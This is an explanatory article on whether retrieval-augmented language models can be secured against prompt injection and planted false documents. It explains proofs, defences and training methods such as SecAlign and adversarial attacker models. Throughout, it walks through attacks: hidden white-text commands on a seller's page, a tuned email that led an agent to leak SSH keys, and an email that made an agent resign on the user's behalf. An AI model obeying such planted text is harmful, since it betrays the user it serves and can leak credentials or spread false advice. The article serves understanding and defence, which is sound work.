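# Can language models used for information retrieval be secured against manipulation with existing methods?

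## How language models retrieve information and how they are manipulated

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it can draw only on what it learned in training, which stops at some date and leaves out private documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents when a question is asked, and the model answers from them. The model can then use this morning's news, a company's manuals or a user's mailbox, and it can name the pages it used. ChatGPT's web search works this way, as do many companies' internal assistants.

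Outsiders can write some of the documents an assistant retrieves. Anyone can publish a web page, and in some organisations customers' support tickets end up in the store the assistant searches. Some of these people want the assistant to give a particular answer. Researchers and developers disagree about whether known methods can secure an assistant against them or whether that requires a different kind of model. Part of the disagreement seems to come from people having different attacks in mind, so this section first explains how an assistant gets from a question to an answer and where an outsider can interfere.

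### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant which household water filter removes lead.

Long before a user asks a question, software cuts the available documents into short passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), the paper that gave the technique its name, used a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An embedding model, a smaller neural network, then converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

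When the question arrives, the embedding model converts it too, and the retriever looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest to it. A common measure is cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u is the question's vector and v the passage's. The value runs from −1 to 1 and rises as the two vectors point in more nearly the same direction. The retriever keeps the K best passages; Lewis and colleagues trained their system with K at 5 and at 10. Nothing in the formula measures whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A confident falsehood about lead filters can score as well as a laboratory report about lead filters.

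Software then joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the K passages end to end. The result is the model's context. It reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is, adds one to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete:

P(answer) = ∏ᵢ p(tokenᵢ | instructions, question, passage 1, …, passage K, token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

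Everything after the vertical bar is one long sequence. Developers can label the passages, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and whether a model can ever reliably treat the passages according to their labels is disputed.

The 2020 system handled its passages differently. In one of its two versions, the model read each passage on its own, together with the question, and the system added up the results:

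p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the K passages z,

where x is the question and y the answer. A bad passage could affect the outcome only through its own term in the sum. In a joined sequence, one sentence in passage 7 can change what the model does with the other nine.

Giving up retrieval would make language models less accurate and harder to update. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues got 44.5% of answers exactly right with a generator of 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best model without retrieval in their comparison had 11 billion parameters and got 36.6%. They could also give their system new facts by replacing its document store, without retraining. Newer assistants search several times for one question, reading the results before searching again. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems,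 points out that every additional search is another chance to pick up a page that an attacker wrote.

### Three ways to steer the answer

To change the answer, an outsider must first get a page into the top K results. That page can contain either a command to the model or a false claim.

In much of the research on these attacks, the experimenters put the malicious text into the model's context themselves, so they did not test whether it would be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding malicious text to 11 standard document collections, the largest with millions of documents, and asking ordinary questions. The malicious text never came up unless it had been tuned for the retriever. Once tuned, it came up nearly every time with eight different embedding models, for as little as $0.21 per targeted question. The attacker could add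 only one document and could not see any of the others. In a full test on a mailbox, a single email led a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to send out the user's SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines, in more than 80% of trials.

The attacker in these tests had to choose a target question in advance and have access to the embedding model. The tests also used fixed research collections, and a web search engine ranks pages on more than the similarity of their text. The near-perfect figure therefore probably applies better to mailboxes and company document stores than to the open web. In any case, a false article needs much less tuning than an unrelated command, because an article about lead filters, for example, is already similar to a question about lead filters.

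The hidden command has a longer history, which began without any retrieval. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter how to divert GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, and the sentence itself contained an order to drop the task and write something else. GPT-3 followed the order. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain such tricks, and GPT-3 followed the order again. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". (A Twitter user had put the same two words together in May, but Willison's post spread them.)

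Willison traced the problem to developers appending a user's text to their own instructions and sending both to the model as one string. Programmers had made the same mistake with databases. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types database code into a field meant for a name, and the database runs it. Sending the command and the data separately prevents this. Willison wanted the same separation for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with their current architecture.

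In Goodside's case the attacker and the user were the same person. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that retrieval removes this limit, because an attacker can leave a command on a page for somebody else's assistant to read. They called this indirect prompt injection and tested it on mock applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant. Using commands hidden from visitors to the page, they got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly, to leave *The New York Times* out of its answers, and to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In one session Bing Chat then searched for support for its false position and cited an irrelevant article.

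These demonstrations show that the attack was possible in 2023, but they give little idea of how often it worked. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, though they remarked that their commands often worked at the first attempt. For ethical reasons they kept their pages off the public web, so Bing Chat read the pages from the researchers' computer through a browser sidebar. In early 2023 they found it hard to imagine a foolproof defence, but they did not prove that none could exist.

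The indirect form is worse than the direct one because it can reach more users. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. A defence that inspects only the user's message will miss the attack, because that message is harmless. Even a product review can carry the attack if the operator feeds reviews into the store. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes the attack as turning "data-level pollution into logic-level control", meaning that text the assistant should treat as information ends up controlling what it does.

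An attacker can also mislead a model without that kind of control, by publishing a false or slanted statement that the retriever finds and the model reports. Retrieval is meant to make a model rely on documents over its own memory, which reduces invented answers but also leaves the model open to invented documents. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "Grounding Paradox". Researchers at Google DeepMind also distinguish the two attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*. Their list of six kinds of trap for AI agents has one entry for hidden instructions and another for authoritative-sounding content that distorts the model's conclusions.

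### The water filter, worked through

The question about lead shows the difference. Suppose there are three water filters, A, B and C. An independent laboratory has certified that A removes lead. B and C improve the water's taste but don't remove lead. The retriever returns ten passages, two of which are poisoned.

| Passages | What they contain | Answer if the model goes along |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 5, 6, 8–10 | Test reports, buying guides and public health advice, all accurate | Filter A |
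| 4 | An article in the style of a news report, with the false statement that laboratory tests found Filter C to remove lead. No command. | Filter C, with the article as its source |
| 7 | The seller's page for Filter B. A line in white letters on a white background commands any AI model that reads the page to recommend Filter B. | Filter B |

If passage 7 succeeds, the model does the seller's task instead of the user's. An engineer who knows nothing about water can read through the context and find the line responsible, and deleting that line changes the answer back to Filter A (leaving passage 4 aside for now).

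Passage 4 is harder to fault. A model that recommends Filter C has done what the user asked, since it read the sources and reported what one of them contained. Every line in the passage could appear in an ordinary article. A reader would notice the problem only by knowing something about Filter C, seeing that the other pages disagree, or finding out who published the piece. The answer may even look better than usual because it comes with a citation. Even if a developer found a perfect way to make the model ignore commands in documents, which would stop it from recommending Filter B, it could still recommend Filter C.

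Zhan and colleagues gave five language models factual claims to judge, drawn from a collection of 150 that human fact-checkers had already settled. Each claim came with ten retrieved passages, of which one, three or five were false and had been written by another model. They then measured how often the tested models gave a wrong verdict, excluding runs in which a model declined to give one. The average error rate was 7.9% with no false passages, 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, so the first false passage accounted for most of the increase.

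Error rates varied widely between models. With one false passage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong in 29.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 71.1%. All five models date from 2024, so these figures should not be read as rates for the assistants people use now. How well they apply to the filter question also depends on how plainly the honest pages contradict the false one. False passages in the flat tone of a news agency misled the models most often (54.8%), followed by formal prose full of citations (42.4%) and rumour (36.9%). In a separate test, the models wrongly rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident (14.5% against 6.8%). Cautious wording did not significantly help them spot false claims. An honest laboratory report on Filter A, written with the caution usual among scientists, may therefore be at a disadvantage against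 passage 4.

Other work supports this. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) measured how often retrieved passages led GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to change their answers to questions they could answer correctly from memory. The rate rose for both models when one of the three retrieved passages was misleading, but it was already 37.8% for GPT-4o and 41.7% for Llama 3.1 when none were. Some apparent manipulation in such experiments is therefore ordinary inconsistency, which a fair test has to subtract. In a case study of a newer model in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence made GPT-5 more inclined to accept a false claim and changed its later advice, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

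### What "secured" can mean

People who say that an assistant is secure, or never will be, may mean quite different things by it.

The strictest meaning of "secured" is a guarantee that no text an attacker could write will change the answer. Programmers have this meaning in mind when they compare prompt injection with SQL injection. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably, and that he wanted to be confident he could secure his software before releasing it. Guarantees can also be conditional. A robustness certificate is a proof that the output stays correct, or within a stated bound, as long as no more than a given number of passages are poisoned. A certificate for one poisoned passage would not cover the water-filter example, which has two.

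A weaker meaning is a low failure rate. Here the developer accepts that some attacks will work and tries to make them rare. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the result sought, and it means little without the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of n succeeds with probability

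1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 1% and n = 100, that comes to about 63%. A rate of 1% may be tolerable against a seller who tries once, but it is poor protection against one who can publish a hundred pages. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works, will succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they can learn from each failed attempt.

The third meaning is limited damage. The developer assumes that an attack will succeed at some point and restricts what the assistant can do when it happens. In the mailbox test by Chang and colleagues, an assistant unable to run programs could not have sent out the SSH keys the way theirs did, even with the malicious email in its context. This is a sensible aim for stolen keys and unauthorised payments, but it helps less when the answer itself is harmful. An assistant that cannot place an order can still recommend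 Filter C, and a household that follows the advice will continue to drink water containing lead.

A security claim must therefore specify both the kind of manipulation and the standard of protection. For example, "hidden commands succeed in fewer than one attempt in a thousand" and "no single false page can change the answer" are both security claims, and either could be true of an assistant without the other.

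### What would count as fundamentally new

The same looseness affects the question of whether securing these assistants takes something fundamentally new. It is useful to separate three grades of novelty.

The lowest grade covers existing methods applied to existing models. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists filters on the model's input and output, more careful prompts, and checks on the finished answer. According to the survey, such defences are not enough in isolation and have to cover retrieval, the assembly of the context and the writing of the answer together. This grade also includes limits on what an assistant may do, methods that compare retrieved sources with one another, and further training on examples of attacks, as long as that training does not change the model's structure or the way it reads its input. In the water filter example, a program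 that strips invisible text from web pages before the model sees them would remove the command in passage 7.

Redesign is the middle grade. The developer changes the model itself, for instance so that it receives instructions and documents through separate channels. The model then has to be retrained, because a model trained on a single sequence has never learned to use a second channel. Researchers know how to attempt this, but they don't yet know whether it works well enough, how much time and money it takes, or how large any loss of general ability would be.

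The highest grade covers methods that nobody has yet. An example would be a model that could tell whether passage 4 is true without independent access to Filter C, the laboratory or a source it has reason to trust. Such a model may not be possible even in principle, since a careful human reader given only the same ten pages could also get it wrong.

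## The view that today's models cannot tell commands from text

David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that there may never be a complete cure for prompt injection (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). Willison had compared the attack with SQL injection when he named it in 2022. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix, and developers may assume that prompt injection has one too.

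If he is right, existing methods can make today's models obey hidden commands less often but cannot rule it out. A guarantee would require a redesigned model or some control outside the model.

### What a parameterised query enforces

SQL injection depends on a program pasting a visitor's text, such as a name, into its own database code. In a parameterised query, the program sends the code with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database determines the query's structure from the developer's code alone and treats the visitor's text as a value to look up. If a visitor types code into the name field, the database just searches for a customer with that text as their name. This happens however the attack is worded, so the developer doesn't have to recognise attacks.

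This works because SQL has a formal grammar. A parser, the program that breaks code into its parts, can therefore tell the query from the value, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. English has no such grammar. In the water filter example, the developer's instruction to answer from the passages and the seller's hidden line about Filter B are both ordinary English sentences, and no rule of grammar determines which has authority.

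David C argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model uses every token the same way, to predict the next one. In his words, "there is only ever 'next token'". He lists three lines of research on the problem: detecting injected commands, training models to prioritize actual instructions over text in the data that resembles them, and marking for the model which text is data. He argues that all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary.

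David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its special privileges on behalf of an outsider who has tricked it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so he advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do.

The next-token argument is weaker than it first appears, because predicting text well often requires keeping track of who is speaking, as in a play. A model trained on enough conversations in which the assistant ignores orders inside documents could learn to predict that the assistant will ignore them again. But the distinction would exist only in what the model had learned, and nobody could check that it held for every input. A parameterised query, by contrast, keeps commands separate from data for every input because of how the database works. David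 C's wording is cautious ("a good chance", "very possible"), and a claim of impossibility would need a proof.

### The Inseparability Theorem

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, June 2026) offers such a proof in five steps.

The first concerns how text enters the model. A language model begins by replacing each token with a vector from a fixed table, called the embedding. It uses the same table for the whole input, so "recommend" gets the same vector in the developer's instructions as on the seller's page. To measure shared vocabulary, Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts (developers' standing instructions to a model) with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages, depending on which of three models' vocabularies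 they used.

Next they define what a secure model would have to do. They call the property Semantic-Faithful Control. Let s be the developer's instructions, and let u and u′ be two pieces of outside text with the same meaning. Then

if u ≡ u′, C(s, u) = C(s, u′),

where C stands for the probabilities of the model's control decisions: whether to refuse, whether to use a tool, whether to write to its memory, and which policy to apply. The meaning of the outside text may affect these decisions. Its encoding may not, so unusual characters or a string of gibberish at the end should make no difference. Real models have already broken this rule. In 2023 other researchers published nearly meaningless strings that, added to a harmful request, turned refusals into compliance on several models.

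The third step asks how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal vectors alone, where a piece of text came from. Suppose an ideal guesser receives one vector, which is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text. The guesser's lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is the largest difference, across all sets of vectors, between the probability that trusted text lands in a set and the probability that untrusted text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text produce vectors in the same proportions, and 1 if they never produce the same vector. The ideal guesser is wrong 5% of the time at a TV of 0.90 and 0.5% of the time at 0.99, and its error reaches zero only when TV is exactly 1.

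Pant and colleagues also measured how far the token frequencies in the two collections overlap. The overlap, which equals 1 − TV, was between 0.517 and 0.547. By the formula, someone shown a single token without its context would guess its origin wrongly about 26% or 27% of the time, even with the best strategy. A model has the context and should do much better.

The fourth step shows that untrusted text reaches the decision. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass information between positions in the text by an operation called attention. At each position, attention computes a weighted sum over the positions the model can see. Pant and colleagues split that sum in two:

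new vector = Σ (weight × value, trusted positions) + Σ (weight × value, untrusted positions).

If a model gives any attention weight to untrusted text, the content of that text enters the vectors that determine what the model does. A developer could force those weights to zero, but the assistant could not then use the pages it had retrieved.

Finally, a command can be written in endless ways. An attacker can paraphrase it, translate it, respell it or add meaningless characters, but training can include only a finite number of versions. Good behaviour on those versions doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing that works solely inside the shared system can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, because untrusted text feeds into the decision, the model cannot identify that text's origin with certainty, and no training set covers every version.

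### Does the proof hold?

The third step assumes that trusted and untrusted vectors still overlap after the first round of attention. Pant and colleagues prove this overlap only for the point where the model looks tokens up in the table. After the first round of attention, the vector for "recommend" also reflects its position and the words around it, so it will usually differ between the instructions and the seller's page. Pant and colleagues argue that a model without an overlap in these later vectors could not process users' text in the same space as its instructions. That doesn't follow, because a model could reserve part of each vector for a reliable mark of origin and use the rest for meaning.

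In support, they compared 300 sequences from instructions with 300 from users in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. The distance was 0.61 at the start, rose to 0.91 by layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the last layer, so the model evidently separates the two kinds of text to some degree. But this distance can't be converted into the TV in the formula, because two sets of vectors with no overlap can still have a moderate discrepancy. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether an ideal guesser would ever be wrong.

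*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers better evidence. Developers wrap each piece of text in tags that give its role, such as "user" for the person asking or "tool" for a web page. Pant and colleagues dismiss such markers because an attacker can forge them. In newer systems, however, the software inserts the tags and users no longer control them, so the model receives a trustworthy record of where the text came from. The important question is whether the model uses that record.

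Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to identify which role tag surrounded a piece of text. They put identical neutral text inside each of five role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The way the messages were written outweighed the new label. Across four open models, the probes still put the probability that the text came from a user at 76% to 88%, and never put the probability that it came from a tool above 20%.

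The confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an AI agent to send out a private file, and sorted the attempts by how strongly the probes classified the planted command as a user's. The success rate was 2% in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. In another experiment, they planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they reworded the text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

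These results make the overlap assumption plausible for the four models tested, which had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues left larger models for future work. They do not claim that the confusion is permanent, and they leave open how model design and training could produce a clean separation. An earlier study that measured the problem using models' outputs is consistent with their results. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, then compared the outputs. A model that separates the two well will carry out the instruction in the first case and ignore it in the second. None of the models they tested did this well. Careful prompting and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

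The last step of the proof has a different problem. Correct behaviour on a finite set of examples guarantees nothing about the rest, but this is true of everything that learns from examples, including spam filters. Pant and colleagues then conclude that the property fails on some version of the text outside the training set. This doesn't follow from their premises, because a model could behave correctly on an untested version even if nobody had proved in advance that it would. Their theorem as stated is only that no guarantee exists, and the argument supports that if one grants the overlap.

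The theorem therefore gives no failure rate. It would hold whether attacks worked one time in three or one time in a billion. The 0.5% in the worked example is how often an ideal guesser errs on typical text, not how often attacks succeed. Attacks could succeed more often, because an attacker can write text that resembles an instruction, or less often, because a model may mistake the origin of a sentence and still not obey it. Pant and colleagues extend the formula to attackers who choose their text and expect the error to approach 50% as the attacker's resources grow, but they say they have not proved this.

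The paper's own trial tested five kinds of attack on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused every time, and the paper concedes that no decision flipped. The refusals did change in length and wording, which the paper takes as a sign that the outside text had reached the relevant part of the computation.

Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from what most people mean by preventing prompt injection. It requires a model to respond consistently to different versions of the same text, so an assistant that obeyed every command on every web page, however the command was written, would satisfy it. An assistant could also violate it harmlessly while never obeying such commands, for instance by looking up a garbled page again when it would have accepted a clean copy. Pant and colleagues treat the failure of this property as proof that prompt injection cannot be fully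 prevented. An argument similar to their finite-coverage argument probably applies to a guarantee that a model never obeys outside commands, but that would be a separate theorem, which they have not written down.

Even a repaired proof would cover control decisions such as refusals and tool use, but not the content of an answer. In the water filter example, the assistant's choice between Filter A and Filter B is content, so the theorem doesn't cover even the seller's hidden command, let alone the false article about Filter C. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem ("if attainable") and adds that separation would not be enough, because false data can mislead even an agent that follows no outside instructions.

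The theorem also does not apply to designs that enforce separation, such as a model with separate channels for instructions and documents, or an external program that decides when the assistant may use a tool. Pant and colleagues cite *ASIDE* (2025), which gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings, as an early example. Their paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, so its gaps matter more than they would in a proof that specialists had checked for years. For now, Ye and colleagues' measurements are better evidence of an architectural weakness than the theorem is.

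### The lesson of buffer overflows

Pant and colleagues instead compare the problem to one in ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the excess spills into memory that controls what the processor does next. A 1972 US Air Force study pointed out the risk of confusing code with data, and it took about three decades of work to bring that risk under control.

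In 1998 a tool called StackGuard began placing check values in memory that an overflow would damage, so the program could detect the overflow. Operating systems started to randomize where things are stored in memory. In 2003 the chip maker AMD introduced a hardware setting that marks regions of memory as non-executable. Attackers found a way around each of these defenses, but getting past all of them together was much harder. Programmers have since been moving to languages such as Rust, Go and Java, which rule out the kind of mistake that causes overflows.

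This history supports the view that developers can live with a flaw in a basic design if they add enough partial defences. It also shows that partial defences can be worth having even when each has a known weakness. Pant and colleagues don't use the comparison in their proof, and it fails in an important way. The hardware setting works because execution is a separate operation for a processor, and no legitimate program needs to execute a customer's name. A language model has no separate execution step to switch off, and a retrieved page has to influence the answer to be useful.

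Attackers got past the non-executable setting by using data to steer code that was already in the program, instead of supplying their own. Similarly, the seller of Filter B could delete the hidden line and plant a claim, such as a false test result.

David C fears that companies will repeat the early history of SQL injection as they build language models into most of their software. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. The Record names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. A decade of breaches led to better default settings, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C doubts that companies can make attacks on language models similarly rare, because there is no equivalent of the parameterised query for them to adopt.

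### Other proofs of impossibility

Several other groups have tried to prove limits on the safety of language models. Most considered a different attacker, a user who wants the model to misbehave, so applying their results to retrieval takes some care.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied what training can achieve. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one,

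P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Each sentence typical of the bad component makes it more probable that the text comes from that component, and the model shifts its weight accordingly. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1. Here β measures how easily a sentence tells the two components apart.

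Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour rarer helps little. For models of the Llama family, the estimates are 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. If log 1/α is 18 and β is 5, α is about one in 66 million, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making the bad component another thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences.

The theorem depends on the mixture describing the model fairly well and on the bad component staying bad whatever the prompt. It doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. An outsider who plants a web page has a harder task than a user, because the page is only part of the context. Wolf and colleagues show that the attack text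 they can guarantee to work gets longer in proportion to any well-behaved text before it, and they suggest that length limits could in theory protect against attacks. Retrieval systems already cut documents into short passages, though an attacker may get more than one into the context.

The remaining results concern filters. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter can block outputs according to their meaning. They first invoke Rice's theorem, which implies that no filter can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is harmful. They admit that this does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. Their second argument, which avoids this problem, is that if a model can encode its output and the recipient knows how to decode it, a filter without the key cannot tell a harmful message from a harmless one.

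For retrieval, the risk depends on who receives the output. A household asking about water filters has no key to decode a hidden message, so a manipulated recommendation has to appear in plain words, which an output filter can at least scan. Stolen data goes to the attacker, who may well have a key. The argument is therefore more worrying for an assistant that can send email than for one that only answers questions.

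Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that do less computation than the model they protect, as most do to save time and money. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message quickly but take a set amount of computation to open. A sufficiently powerful model can open the message and follow the harmful instruction inside, while a much faster filter cannot detect that there is one. The proof shows that such models can exist, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The authors accept that the model they construct may be contrived, and an assistant that doesn't solve puzzles it finds on web pages would not be vulnerable in this way. They reply that flaws that first looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016.

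In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a program that rewrites prompts before they reach the model can't do three things at once: leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every output safe. Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how badly the model responds to a prompt, and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. The program must leave prompts with scores of 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. If it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which scores exactly 0.5 and so isn't safe.

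Letting through one borderline prompt does little harm. To show that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts survives, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the score rises faster near the limit than the program can lower it. They also exclude any defence that rejects inputs, because a tiny change could then move a prompt from accepted to blocked, which breaks the requirement to treat similar prompts similarly. This is a large exclusion for a retrieval assistant, because a filter that finds one of ten pages suspicious can discard that page instead of rewriting it and let the model answer from the other nine.

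## The view that training and filtering can make manipulation rare

Even a sound proof that manipulation cannot be prevented entirely would not show how often attacks succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, accept that they have not solved prompt injection. They aim to make successful attacks rare by training existing models better and screening what those models read.

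OpenAI took this view in December 2025, after strengthening the defences of Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It was still optimistic that finding new attacks early and countering them quickly could "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time".

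The comparison with scams works up to a point. Phishing emails have never gone away, yet most people still use email. But a con artist has to deceive people one at a time, and people differ. Users of an assistant all rely on copies of the same model, so a page that hijacks one copy can probably hijack the others. Anthropic makes this point in the system card (a developer's published report on a new model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model of November 2025. The uniformity also helps defenders. When OpenAI retrained the model in Atlas, every user got the more resistant version, whereas no one can retrain the whole public to resist phishing at once.

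### Marking untrusted text

The easiest method is to mark where the retrieved passages begin and end, and to tell the model in its instructions that nothing between the marks is a command. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described three versions of this method, which they called "spotlighting". In the simplest, the software puts a delimiter before and after the passage. Another inserts a special character between all the words, so that every part of the text is marked. The third converts the passage into a code that the model can read but that looks nothing like ordinary instructions.

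An attacker can forge the delimiter unless the developer chooses it at random or deletes it from incoming text. Even accurate marks may not be enough, since the models that Ye and colleagues tested gave more weight to a message's style than to its label. Developers therefore also train models to act on the marks.

### Training on examples of attacks

In 2024, OpenAI's researchers described one such kind of training, which they called the instruction hierarchy. It ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's messages second, and web pages and other tool results last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, the model should answer in Spanish if the user asks it to and the developer has said nothing about languages. When instructions conflict, the model should answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent.

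For web pages, the researchers used a simpler rule, that the model should ignore every instruction on a page. In the water filter example, the training input would contain the user's question and the seller's page, including its hidden line about Filter B. The target answer would be the one the model gives when that line is missing.

StruQ, a method that Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, combines marking with training. A program in front of the model puts the developer's instruction and the outside text into separate fields and marks the fields with reserved tokens. It deletes those tokens from the outside text so that an attacker can't forge a mark. The researchers then train the model on a mixture of clean examples and examples with a second instruction planted in the data field. In both cases, the target output is the answer to the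 instruction in the instruction field.

Only the program in front of the model works like a parameterised query. Whether the model ignores a command in the data field still depends on its training.

SecAlign, a later method from Berkeley and Meta researchers, adds the wrong answer to the training data. Each example has three parts:

- an input x, with a command planted in the data;
- a preferred answer y⁺, which responds to the real instruction;
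- a rejected answer y⁻, which responds to the planted command.

For the water filter, y⁺ would recommend Filter A and y⁻ Filter B. The training method is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy made before training, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the changes count. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

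StruQ trains a model to make the right answer more likely, but its training doesn't refer directly to the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign, in effect, rewards the model for widening the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. Its formula doesn't measure whether either answer is true. The method works because the researchers know which instruction they planted, and therefore which answer to reject.

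An attacker may still come up with something the training examples didn't include. Developers have responded by automating the search for new attacks.

### Training against an automated attacker

For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacker writes a command to hide in content such as an email and sends it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the agent on that content and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the command several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model after each trial to make whatever led to success more likely. This method suits attacks that take dozens of steps and can only be judged at the end.

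One attack that came out of this process was an email containing a command to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trained the browser agent on the attacks that still worked against it, and used the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. OpenAI argues that outsiders will struggle to keep up because they have less computing power and can't see the agent's private reasoning. This is plausible for attackers with few resources, such as most sellers of water filters, but less convincing for an attacker with a large budget. The company also says that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees "challenging".

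*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's next system, which trained an attacker and the models defending against it at the same time. The attacker, GPT-Red, earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task. Completing the task matters because a model that refused to read web pages would be very hard to hijack but useless for retrieval. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger or different attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI used about as much computation on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this kind, and used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6.

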